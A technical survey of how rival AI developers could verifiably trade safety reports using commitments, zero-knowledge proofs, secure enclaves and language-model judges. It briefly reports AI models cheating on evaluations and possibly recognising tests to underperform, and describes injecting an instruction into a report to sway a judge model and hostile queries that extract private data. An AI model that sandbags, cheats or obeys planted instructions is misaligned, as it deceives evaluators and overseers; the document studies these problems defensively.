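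In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) use commitments for a similar purpose. Their system, Arc, lets people audit AI models whose owners keep the data and weights secret. Without commitments, a bank that had trained a model on biased data could submit cleaner data to the auditor. Arc gives each customer a short receipt that ties a prediction to the original model and training data, and the audit accepts only inputs that match the receipt. Arc checks inputs up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives Lycklama and colleagues tested, which would help if the developers wanted to enter whole datasets instead of single scores.

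A also needs to know that B's key will open the right file. Yao and colleagues' protocol for buying documents includes a proof of this. The seller encrypts the document with a key k and sends the buyer the encrypted file and a hash of k. The seller then proves that the key with this hash decrypts the file to the document the buyer selected. The seller can collect the buyer's payment only by publishing k before a deadline, much as a developer would recover its Bitcoin deposit. If two developers bought each other's reports this way, the price would serve the same purpose as the deposit, so it would have to exceed what either could gain by withholding its key.

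The proof that a key opens the right file doesn't show that the file is useful, but B can sometimes prove that too. If the report describes a jailbreak, B could prove that it contains a prompt that makes B's committed model answer a forbidden question, according to a classifier both sides accept. FlashProve can't do this as it stands, because the proof would have to hide the prompt and the reply as well as the weights. With such a proof, A would know that the jailbreak worked on at least one model before trading its own report for B's.

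## Sealed hardware as the go-between

An enclave, a sealed part of a processor, could already run the jailbreak test that FlashProve can't prove. Developer B would load its model and the secret prompt into the enclave, an agreed program would try the prompt, and developer A would see only whether it worked. The test would also run much faster than a proof, because enclaves add less than 7% overhead in the benchmarks that Duddu and He cite.

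In return, both developers have to trust the company that made the chip and whoever has physical possession of the machine. Attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025 show how much depends on trusting whoever has the machine.

### What the chip signs

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that trust starts with secret numbers the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.

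As the enclave starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system to the application. A common way to combine the fingerprints is

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next layer)),

so a change to any layer changes the final value, m. The attestation covers m, the verifier's random number and a public key, pk, that the enclave has just created:

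σ = Sign(m, random number, pk).

A and B encrypt their reports with pk. Only the program with fingerprint m holds the matching private key, so nobody can show A an enclave running that program and then divert A's report to a different machine. The private key disappears when the enclave shuts down, so B can't restart the program later and feed it A's old report with a different score from B.

The fingerprint is useful to A only if A can connect it to source code it has read. Ideally, A compiles the code itself and gets exactly the same m. That isn't possible for the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because the manufacturer keeps them secret. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves, points out that a verifier can also use the fingerprints to refuse any version with a known flaw.

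Attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) stresses. If a typo makes the agreed program release reports at a score of 6 instead of 60, the chip will still sign the attestation.

With the rule that both models must score at least 60, an exchange would go like this:

1. A and B agree on the source code, and each compiles it to find m.
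2. A cloud company starts the enclave.
3. A and B each send a random number and check the signed reply.
4. Each encrypts its score and report with pk and sends them to the enclave.
5. The program applies the rule and sends each developer either the other's report or a refusal.
6. The program erases everything and shuts down.

B could load its model and have the program run the test on it, instead of typing in a score. Duddu and He's system signs hashes of the model, the inputs and the output together. The other side gets much the same statement as it would from a zero-knowledge proof, though the statement is only as reliable as the chip. Hashing a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute, and signing the results afterwards added less than 0.2% to the running time.

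An enclave doesn't fully solve the problem of fair exchange. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, the host's only special privilege is the ability to switch the enclave off. But if B hosts the machine, it can wait until it receives A's report and then cut the power before its own report reaches A. A cloud company with no interest in either report would have no reason to do this.

### Two trials between developers and evaluators

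The 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each organisation ran a server that held its real asset, either the model or the evaluation questions, and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the evaluation code using the mock versions, without seeing the real ones. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The servers then sent GPT-2 and five rows of biology data to the enclave, which returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

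With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and deliver the result. People spent the other 96% preparing and approving the computation.

The two sides kept less secret in the trial than they would have to in a real exchange. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code. A developer with a secret design would want to hide the code that runs its model, but then the other side would have to approve a program it couldn't read.

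Trask, Messing and colleagues propose a solution. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that reveal nothing on their own. The owner can black out parts of the code, and a checking tool then confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on prompts from a reserve held by MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own unreleased prompts.

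*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the model's replies were also hidden from Google DeepMind.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
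| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of public biology data | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Processors | AMD and Nvidia | Intel and Nvidia |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Services that checked the attestation | Microsoft's and Nvidia's | Google's |

The technical report on the 2026 trial, by Trask, Messing and colleagues, gives neither run times nor the model's scores. Its estimate that enclaves add less than 5% to the computation comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, reports a similar result, with just under 1% of extra delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs.

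Looking inside a model adds more overhead. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers enclaves for AI, reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33% to 38% for work on a model's internal calculations. Rivals might want this access because it could help them spot a model that is hiding its abilities. According to the proposal *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the hardware is ready for such work, but somebody still has to build and test the software that would control what evaluators can see.

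AVERI also couldn't check several things in the 2026 trial. Gemini's software relied on proprietary components, and replacing them all would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code was neither inspected nor covered by the list of safe operations. AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

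The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to cheat a user. Here the cloud company was Google, the same company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. AVERI's decision still seems reasonable, since Google would have risked a scandal just to see some test questions. If the enclave had held a rival's best elicitation methods, Google would have been much more tempted to cheat.

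Both trials paired a developer with an evaluator. An evaluator mostly wants test results and doesn't sell a competing model, so it has little to gain from stealing the weights. A and B, by contrast, would each want what the other was trying to protect, and would employ engineers capable of looking for flaws in the enclave.

Competing companies already rely on this hardware. Google Cloud says it runs part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's customers, in enclaves on Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple and Google compete in smartphones, so this is decent evidence that a company will put sensitive data in a competitor's data center. But Google is only the host and isn't supposed to receive any of Apple's data at the end.

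### Agents that bargain and then forget

A negotiation can also take place inside an enclave. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson et al.) models a seller with an idea and a buyer who won't pay before seeing it. Suppose the idea is worth $10 million if the buyer invests in it and $4 million if the seller has to develop it alone. If the seller explains the idea first, the buyer can use it without paying, so the seller keeps quiet and the extra $6 million is never earned.

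With an enclave, each side sends an AI agent to bargain on its behalf. The seller's agent reveals the idea, the buyer's agent assesses it, and they try to agree on a price. If they succeed, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either agent walks away, the enclave deletes everything, including the agents' memory of the conversation.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of

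P = ω(1 + α) / 2,

where ω is the value of the idea and α is the fraction of it that the seller could earn alone. Here ω is $10 million and α is 0.4, so the price is $7 million and each side ends up $3 million better off. The paper's main theorem states that if the agents are faithful and the enclave is secure enough for an idea of this value, there is only one equilibrium: the seller reveals everything to the agents, and they trade at this price.

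An agent that reads the whole report could notice problems that proofs of selected facts can miss. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, gets proof that the seller's product can lift 10,000 pounds, and then finds that the product is an elephant. Similarly, B could prove that its report contains a working jailbreak, and A could trade for the report and then discover that the jailbreak has been on the internet for months.

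The theorem needs the enclave to be "secure enough", and the paper gives this a definition. The seller splits the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that k providers would have to collude to steal it. Each provider's breach comes to light with probability p, and a provider that is caught pays a penalty C. The colluders get away with it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and share the value of the idea. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

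ω ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

For example, if p is 20% and C is $100 million, one provider can safely hold an idea worth up to $25 million, while three can hold one worth about $286 million. (An intermediate line in the paper uses pᵏ as the chance of detection, which would require every breach to be detected. The final formula, used here, makes more sense.) If the idea is worth more than the limit, the seller reveals only part of it.

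Splitting the secret works well for storage, but it is less clear how this would work during the negotiation. An agent has to read the report to judge it, so either one enclave holds the whole report or several enclaves have to run a language model jointly, with all the delays of secure multiparty computation.

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes. The buyer can give its agent a fixed budget, and the seller's agent can refuse low offers. In one of the paper's examples, the budget raises the payment error the buyer can tolerate from 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where the most valuable idea is worth 1.

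If A and B sent agents to trade reports instead of money, they wouldn't need to fix a threshold of 60 in advance, because the agents could look for parts of the two reports that seemed equally valuable. But a budget can't limit A's loss if its agent trades A's best elicitation methods for something worthless. A would have to tell its agent exactly which parts it was allowed to trade.

### A language model as the judge

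It is hard to design a circuit that checks whether two reports describe the same danger, because nobody can list every way of describing one. Shumailov and colleagues proposed using a language model as the go-between for such conditions. They suggest that the parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, research groups submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing with one another. Developers could do the same with lists of dangerous capabilities.

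They also suggest using a public model to check private code. This could have partly filled the gap in the Gemini trial, since a model inside the enclave could have read Google's proprietary components and reported whether any looked able to send the prompts out.

A public demonstration from 2026 shows how such an agreement might work. Both sides sign a plan that lists every step, each either ordinary code or a prompt for a named open model. In the main example, a user uploads some chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. A model checks that the question is within the agreed scope, and the company receives only the totals. The demonstration isn't secure enough for real use, because anyone can log in as either side.

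The judge can make mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, a thousand small networks whose points had been coloured with three colours, and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time, and it recognised 14% of the correct colourings. It was more often able to write a correct program for the task, so the paper's remedy is to put exact rules in code. That is still sensible, although current models are much stronger. In the example with A and B, code would compare the scores with 60, and the model would decide only whether the reports described the same danger.

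Duddu and He tested a task closer to that one. Several parties each held a private set of short texts, and a model had to name the categories common to all the sets. The protected systems scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false matches. All three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a larger model would probably do better.

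Someone can also trick the judge into revealing what it has read. In Duddu and He's three tasks, hostile queries made unprotected models reveal private information 49% to 100% of the time. The team cut the rate to 4% or less by training the models to resist such queries and adding a second model that checks every answer and rewrites any that reveal private information. The check took 8.6 seconds and a rewrite another 29.4 seconds, which would hardly matter for an exchange that happens a few times a year.

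Even 4% is too high if B can keep trying. If each query had an independent 4% chance of success, B would have an 87% chance of extracting something within 50 queries. The tests also relied on software to mark the sensitive words, such as names and places, in advance. An elicitation method spread over several paragraphs would be much harder to mark. Allowing the model to answer only yes or no would help more, because each answer could reveal very little.

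That wouldn't stop B from trying to change the answer. B could add a sentence to its report instructing the model to answer yes. Both developers need to inspect the model before they trust it, so B would have its own copy and could test different wordings on it until one worked. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models have this weakness.

One defence is to use several models and release the reports only if every model detects a match, so that B would have to fool all of them. But honest exchanges would fail more often. If each of five models recognised a true match 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would do so only 59% of the time. This may still be worth it, because A and B can appeal against a wrong refusal or try again, but can't take back a report once it is released.

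Each developer could also add a secret filter that scans the other's report for such tricks. B couldn't practise against a filter it had never seen. But A's filter would read B's report, so B would have to make sure the filter could send out only a warning.

### Why it matters who holds the machine

In 2025 researchers disclosed several attacks that require physical access to the machine. In one, TEE.fail, a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, SecurityWeek reports. The team extracted the keys that sign attestations on Intel and AMD systems, and could also use such keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI processors.

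Someone with a stolen attestation key can run a program that copies everything it receives, while signing a statement that the agreed program is running. A's checks would all pass, so an attestation from a machine in B's own building is weak evidence.

Moving the exchange to a neutral data centre helps, but A also has to be sure that the attestation comes from a machine there. Otherwise, B could extract a key from a chip it bought and use it to pose as the neutral machine. Stephenson and colleagues recommend supplementing enclaves with a "proof of cloud", which is meant to guard against physical access.

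Intel and AMD responded that they don't promise their products will resist physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the attacks to how current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change, and notes that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. But physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from one line of AMD server chips.

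An exchange that has already finished is much safer because the enclave's private key and memory are gone. An attacker who steals the chip's signing key a year later can forge new attestations but can't use that key to read the old reports.

Two companies in the same country could probably accept these risks. They could rent a machine from a cloud company, write penalties into the contract and send people to inspect the building. A neutral host might be hard to find, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models themselves. But the chipmaker sells to both sides, and would lose customers everywhere if it helped one of them cheat.

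### A chip from the other side's country

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese ministry would have to worry about the manufacturer as well as about somebody tampering with the machine. The manufacturer decides which keys count as genuine. If American intelligence agencies obtained its certification keys, by court order or theft, they could certify an ordinary computer as an enclave without touching the real one. An American agency would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

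Penalties don't solve this problem. In Stephenson and colleagues' formula, the value that enclaves can safely protect is proportional to the penalty C. A chipmaker that obeys a secret order from its own government may face no penalty, in which case C is zero and the enclaves can't safely protect anything of value.

The two states could run the same program on an American chip and a Chinese one, and accept the answer only if both chips gave the same result. This would protect against a chip that gives false answers, but it would weaken secrecy, because each chip would hold both reports and could leak them. The states could instead give each chip only random-looking shares of the data. That would protect the reports as long as at least one chip was not compromised, but the chips would then have to use secure multiparty computation, which would remove the enclaves' main advantage, speed.

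The other obvious idea is to inspect the hardware. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip built to run one model. Inspectors could X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints. Kowitt and colleagues took a similar approach with a warhead detector made of about 500 simple parts. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and slightly changing a few of them could create a hidden flaw.

States could rely more on a guarded room than on the chip inside it. Shumailov and colleagues' hypothetical device sits in a cage that blocks radio signals, and it loses its memory when the power goes off. Two delegations could guard the room together, bring in their reports on drives, watch the machine print a yes or a no, and then destroy the machine. A chip with a hidden flaw could still read the reports, but it would have almost no way to send them anywhere. The destroyed processor would probably cost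 some tens of thousands of dollars, a trivial amount for a government. If the answer was yes, the delegations could hand each other the drives at the same moment.

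## Whether the inputs are true and complete

None of these tools stops a developer from lying about its score. If developer B's model scored only 40 on the shared bioweapons test, B can enter 70 with an invented report and receive developer A's real report. A will discover the fraud when it tries B's elicitation methods and they don't work, but B will already have A's report.

The protocol has worked as designed, because even a perfect intermediary would have accepted the 70. *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (2024) uses a definition of security in which honest parties enter their real inputs, while the attacker can choose any inputs for the parties it controls. "Secure" therefore means that the answer is right for the numbers entered, even if those numbers are false.

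### Would a selfish developer tell the truth?

*Non-cooperative computation* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2005) studies when self-interested parties will voluntarily enter true inputs. Each party holds one bit and declares it, truthfully or not, to a trusted centre, which applies an agreed function and announces the result to everyone. Each party wants above all to know the right answer, and secondarily wants somebody else to get it wrong. It therefore has reason to lie if it could mislead another party and still work out the right answer itself. The paper's example is a group of biologists who have each decoded part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish, but would rather be the only author.

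Some functions fail because a party can lie about its input and still recover the right answer. If the function is XOR, B can declare the opposite of its real bit, which always flips the announced answer. B then flips the answer back in private, and A is left with the wrong one. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such functions reversible.

Other functions fail because a party may know the answer before the computation starts. These are called dominated. The rule that both models must score at least 60 is one of them, because it is an AND of two bits. If B's model scores 40, B already knows that the true answer is no, and reporting the score truthfully would teach it nothing more. If B claims a high score instead, it learns which side of 60 A is on. When A's own score is high, A gets a "yes" and wrongly concludes that B has found the same danger. A developer with a high score has no such reason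 to lie, because a false low score would always produce a "no" and hide the real answer from it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium if and only if the function is neither reversible nor dominated. When two rivals hold one bit each, no useful function meets this condition. Of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, two ignore both bits, four depend on one party's bit alone, two are XOR and its opposite, and eight are variants of AND and OR. Only the two that ignore both bits meet the condition.

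A third developer helps. Suppose A, B and C want to know whether at least two of their three models scored 60 or more, and B's model scored below 60.

| Scores of A and C | True answer | Answer if B claims a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | Yes | Yes |
| One high, one low | No | Yes |
| Both low | No | No |

If B lies and hears "yes", it can't tell which of the first two rows it is in, so lying keeps it from learning the right answer. Shoham and Tennenholtz add that, for similar reasons, a group can truthfully find its second-highest number but not its highest.

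This favorable result holds only when the answer is all the parties stand to gain. If a "yes" also released everyone's reports, B would claim a high score to get them, even if that made the answer wrong. The parties' preferences may also be less favorable to honesty than the model assumes. *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation* (McGrew, Porter and Shoham) shows that if parties care more about keeping others ignorant than about learning the answer, no function makes truthful reporting an equilibrium. *Data Curation from Privacy-Aware Agents* (Shahmoon, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2022) finds a similar limit for parties who care about their own secrets. In that case, a truthful equilibrium exists only if no party's loss from disclosure outweighs the value of the answer.

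### Paying developers to admit low scores

Shoham and Tennenholtz show that small payments can give developers a reason to report their scores truthfully when the function being computed is AND. The centre pays a small amount to anyone who declares a low score. A low scorer then tells the truth because it prefers the money to misleading its rival. A high scorer still tells the truth, provided that it values the right answer more than the payment.

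The payment can be tiny because misleading the rival is only a tie-breaker in this model. A swap of reports raises the stakes, and then the method breaks down. Let q be the chance that the other developer declares a high score, and let V(alone) and V(both) be the values of cheating and of an honest swap, as in the deposit formula. The payment m for a low score has to satisfy

q × V(alone) ≤ m ≤ q × V(both).

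The left side stops low scorers from lying, and the right side stops high scorers from taking the money and staying out of the exchange. But V(alone) is larger than V(both), so no payment can satisfy both conditions.

If the two scores tend to move together, as they might for developers at a similar stage, Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that payments can make any yes-or-no function work. The centre can turn a declaration into a bet on what the other party will declare. Suppose A's score is high 80% of the time when B's is high, but only 30% of the time when B's is low. Anyone who declares a high score wins 1 unit if the other does too and loses 4 units otherwise. On average, an honest high scorer breaks even and a liar loses 2.5 units.

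If A's report is worth $100 million to B, a lie that works 30% of the time is worth $30 million, so a unit has to be worth more than $12 million. An honest B would then lose about $48 million one time in five. A company's board would probably not agree to that, and a government would be even less likely to. Both sides would also first have to agree on the probabilities.

### Trading findings one for one

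Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang (2018), in *Sharing information with competitors*, change the exchange instead of adding money. Different parties can receive different information, and each party's payoff is what it learns minus the most that any rival learns:

u_i = v_i − max v_j, taken over every other party j.

With two parties, the solution is to swap items one for one until one of them runs out. Suppose A has found eight hazards and B has found five, with three on both lists. A has five that B lacks, and B has two that A lacks, so they swap two each. B can't gain an advantage by hiding one of its two, because it would then receive one fewer.

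Brânzei and colleagues have a more complicated method for three parties. For larger groups, they solve the problem only when each party must submit either its whole list or nothing.

The drawback is that three of A's hazards never reach B, and they may be the three that B most needs to fix. The method also counts every item equally, although a minor jailbreak matters far less than a new elicitation method. Most importantly for A and B, the parties in this model can hide items but can't invent them. Incentives alone can therefore deal with a developer that withholds findings, but invented findings require a separate check. Brânzei and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority might sign the inputs, or that the parties might detect fakes afterwards and punish whoever submitted them, either in court or in later rounds.

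### When experts have to mark the answers

A zero-knowledge proof can stop B from inventing a score if a computer can mark the test, but many questions about biological risk have no answer key. Suppose the test has 50 open questions and experts give each reply 0, 1 or 2 marks, for a total out of 100. B wants to prove that its model scored at least 60 without showing A the replies, which might contain usable instructions for a weapon.

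*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that claims of the form "I hold secret data w that passes this check, given the oracle's answers" can't always have a zero-knowledge proof. The oracle is an outside source that the computation consults, such as a physician's judgement, a laboratory measurement or the web.

The proof uses an imaginary table with one row for every possible molecule and one column for every laboratory test, filled in at random with passes and fails. A developer claims to know a molecule that passes every test. If no such molecule exists, a cheat can pick a row at random, pretend that every result in it is a pass, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. The checker then receives exactly the messages it would have received if the molecule were real. It can discover the fraud only by running the tests on that molecule, which requires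 knowing which molecule it is. Any proof that reliably catches the cheat must therefore also reveal an honest developer's molecule.

The result holds even if the checker is allowed to run much longer than the original computation, and even if the proof may leak part of the secret, as long as the checker can't recover all of it. Adding a second AI system to argue against the first doesn't help. But the result shows only that some claims have no such proof, and it depends on answers that nobody can predict without asking the source. Marks from a published answer key are predictable, which is why proofs work for multiple-choice tests.

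The remedy is for the source to sign its answers. When it receives a question q, it returns an answer a together with a signature on both:

σ = Sign(sk, (q, a)),

where sk is the source's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without asking the question again. B then proves that it holds replies and signed marks, that every signature is valid, and that the marks add up to at least 60. This is an ordinary computation, so standard zero-knowledge proofs can handle it. Chiesa and colleagues show that the method works for every computation of this kind, assuming only a hash function for which nobody can find collisions. Sealed declarations already need that.

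For the biology test, the experts' signature on each mark would also have to identify the question and the attempt. Otherwise, B could submit twenty replies to each question and use the best. Experts also can't tell whether a model or one of B's own biologists wrote a reply, so B would need either a proof that its committed model produced the text or an enclave that runs the model and signs its output.

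The experts see every reply they mark, so both developers have to trust them to mark honestly, keep what they see confidential and protect their signing key. B could limit what any one expert knows by giving ten experts five replies each. If a single institute marks the whole test, it can sign just the total. The joint computation would then accept only a score signed by the institute, so if B scored 40, it could enter only 40.

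### A six-millisecond proof of the wrong number

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that shows that proofs are now fast and small, but that this helps little with false inputs. In the main example, an AI agent placing a client's $7.35 million order has to prove that the amount is under a $10 million cap without disclosing it. On one ordinary processor core, a proof of this type takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1 millisecond to check, and it takes up 608 bytes.

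The system resisted attacks on the proof itself. It would not produce a proof for an order of $12.5 million, and 2,000 random attempts to forge part of a proof in a simpler version all failed. But an agent that commits to $7.35 million when the order is really for $12.5 million still gets a valid proof, because the proof concerns the committed value and does not show that it matches the official record. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

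One fix is for the record system to sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna also proposes having an enclave read the record and make the commitment. The enclave's attestation includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof incorporates a hash of the attestation, so a cheater can't pair a genuine attestation with a different proof. So far this part has run only with a mock attestation service whose secret key anyone can work out, so it shows that the steps work together but provides no security yet.

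Even on real hardware, the attestation would show which program made the commitment, but not what data it was given. In Amazon's enclaves, for example, all data arrives through the host machine, which might belong to the party under suspicion. Gopalakrishna proposes that the enclave open its own encrypted connection to the record system, and that the attested program contain what it needs to recognise that system.

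*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) deals with a similar problem for approved model weights. In that case, the software that loads the weights has to hash the exact bytes it passes on, because a hash declared by the host isn't enough.

A is in a worse position than the bank in this example, because a bank's order system is a reasonable authority on the bank's orders, while B's employees can edit B's evaluation database. A signature from that database proves only that somebody at B recorded a 70. For a test score, the enclave should run the test itself.

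### What an evaluator's signature is worth

An independent evaluator is the most obvious signer, and METR already works with several rival developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR ran an agreed test at A and at B and signed both scores, neither developer could enter a false score without METR's help.

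A signature on a broader judgement would be worth less, because the judgement depends heavily on what the evaluator could check and may be disputed even when signed. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. After its assessment of Anthropic in October, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

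Thresholds can also cause problems, because a true statement can still mislead. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the private version of the report, it was plausible that the company did exceed that factor. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If a release condition had depended on whether the factor was at least 2, Anthropic could have entered "no" without lying.

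A signed certificate should therefore state whether the evaluator ran the test or read about it, which model was tested, how many attempts were made, and how uncertain the result is. The release condition can then require a particular kind of certificate, not just a number.

### Logs, spot checks and penalties

B could also run the test several times and report a real result but leave out worse ones. Suppose its model averages 55 on the test, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs. A single run reaches 60 about 5% of the time, but the best of ten runs does so about 39% of the time.

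To prevent this, B should commit to its plan before it starts the evaluation. It seals an entry that names the model, the questions, the prompts and the number of attempts, and sends A the hash. If an entry has no result attached, A can tell that something is missing. B could still practise on an unlogged machine, so it is better for the evaluator to withhold the questions until B has sealed the entry.

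Random spot checks save work when a log is long, but they are poor at finding a single false entry. If one of the 1,024 entries in B's log is false, ten random checks have about a 1% chance of finding it. When one score decides whether a valuable report is shared, A should insist on checking that score every time.

If a check can happen only after the exchange, B has to fear the penalty. Suppose A's report is worth V to B, A checks with probability p, and a check recognises a false score with probability d. Lying doesn't pay if the penalty F satisfies

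p × d × F > V.

If a report is worth $30 million, 10% of exchanges are checked, and a check catches a lie 90% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $333 million to deter lying. Checking half of all exchanges lowers this to about $67 million. Large companies could write such a penalty into a contract, although they would argue about whether a wrong score was a lie or a mistake. Two states would mostly have to rely on the threat of ending the exchange, which is weak if one stolen report is worth more than all the later ones.

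Penalties also don't deter false statements that everyone involved believes. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Before anyone noticed, a manager could have sincerely signed a declaration that the filters were always on. Random checks would have caught the error only if they had included the contractors' chats.

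### What a developer doesn't declare

Signed scores and unseen questions make it difficult for a developer to claim too much, but it is much harder to stop one from declaring too little. Even an evaluator can't easily tell whether a low score is genuine. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

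The release condition affects how thoroughly developers test. If both scores must be at least 60, a developer that tests weakly won't meet the condition and never sees its rival's report, so it has some reason to test properly. If each developer instead has to declare that it has found no dangerous capability, it has a reason to test less, so that it is less likely to find one.

Incidents are especially easy to miss. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic found out in August 2026 about an incident from January, after searching 481 million transcripts and picking out 9.2 million for closer review. It also notes that legal duties to report begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. If a release condition had required Anthropic to state in May whether it had had such an incident, an honest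 "no" would have been wrong. Developers could instead declare how many transcripts they searched, by what method, and what they found. A rival could then give less weight to a "no" that followed a small search.

The model itself may also recognise a test and perform below its ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. If Anthropic can't rule this out with full access to its own models, a rival with only a signed score can't either.

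Evaluators have had some success in detecting deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely. The same review caught many cases of the model cheating. METR also drew confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, so part of the evidence that the input was sound also depended on OpenAI's honesty.

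Finally, a developer may have a model that it hasn't mentioned. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. Before that report, a rival could have received valid proofs about every public Claude model without learning anything about Model 2.

Records of computing power are probably the best way to look for a hidden model, but they would have to be very accurate. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations would take 10,000 H100 processors about 17 days, assuming each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For a developer with 100,000 of them, that is about half a percent of a year's capacity. The developer could also rent processors elsewhere under another name, or start from somebody else's published model and do only the last, much smaller part of the training. A right to challenge, like the one in the North Korean escrow,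 would help only if A already suspected a particular data centre or project.

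## What the answer itself gives away

A perfectly secure protocol with true inputs can still reveal too much through its answer. The protocol guarantees only that the parties learn no more than they would from a perfect intermediary, which would still have to give them the answer. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) treats controlling what people can infer from that answer as a separate field of research. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) explains that deciding what to compute is a different problem from deciding how to compute it.

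Some functions reveal each party's input to the other. If developers A and B securely compute the average of their scores, each can double the answer and subtract its own score to get the other's. The same happens if each holds one bit and they compute the XOR. For this reason, *Channels of Small Log-Ratio Leakage and Characterization of Two-Party Differentially Private Computation* (2021) calls the standard guarantee of secure computation "sometimes very weak". Checking the rule that both models must score at least 60 still leaks some information, but much less.

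### What a refusal reveals

Chaum, Damgård and van de Graaf (1988), in *Multiparty Computations Ensuring Privacy of Each Party's Input*, illustrate the same rule with two people who have just met. Alice and Bob each secretly enter whether they want a date, and they learn only whether both said yes. If Alice enters "no", the answer will be no whatever Bob enters, so she learns nothing about him. If she enters "yes" and the answer is no, she knows Bob isn't interested. Chaum and colleagues note that this kind of inference "can never be avoided".

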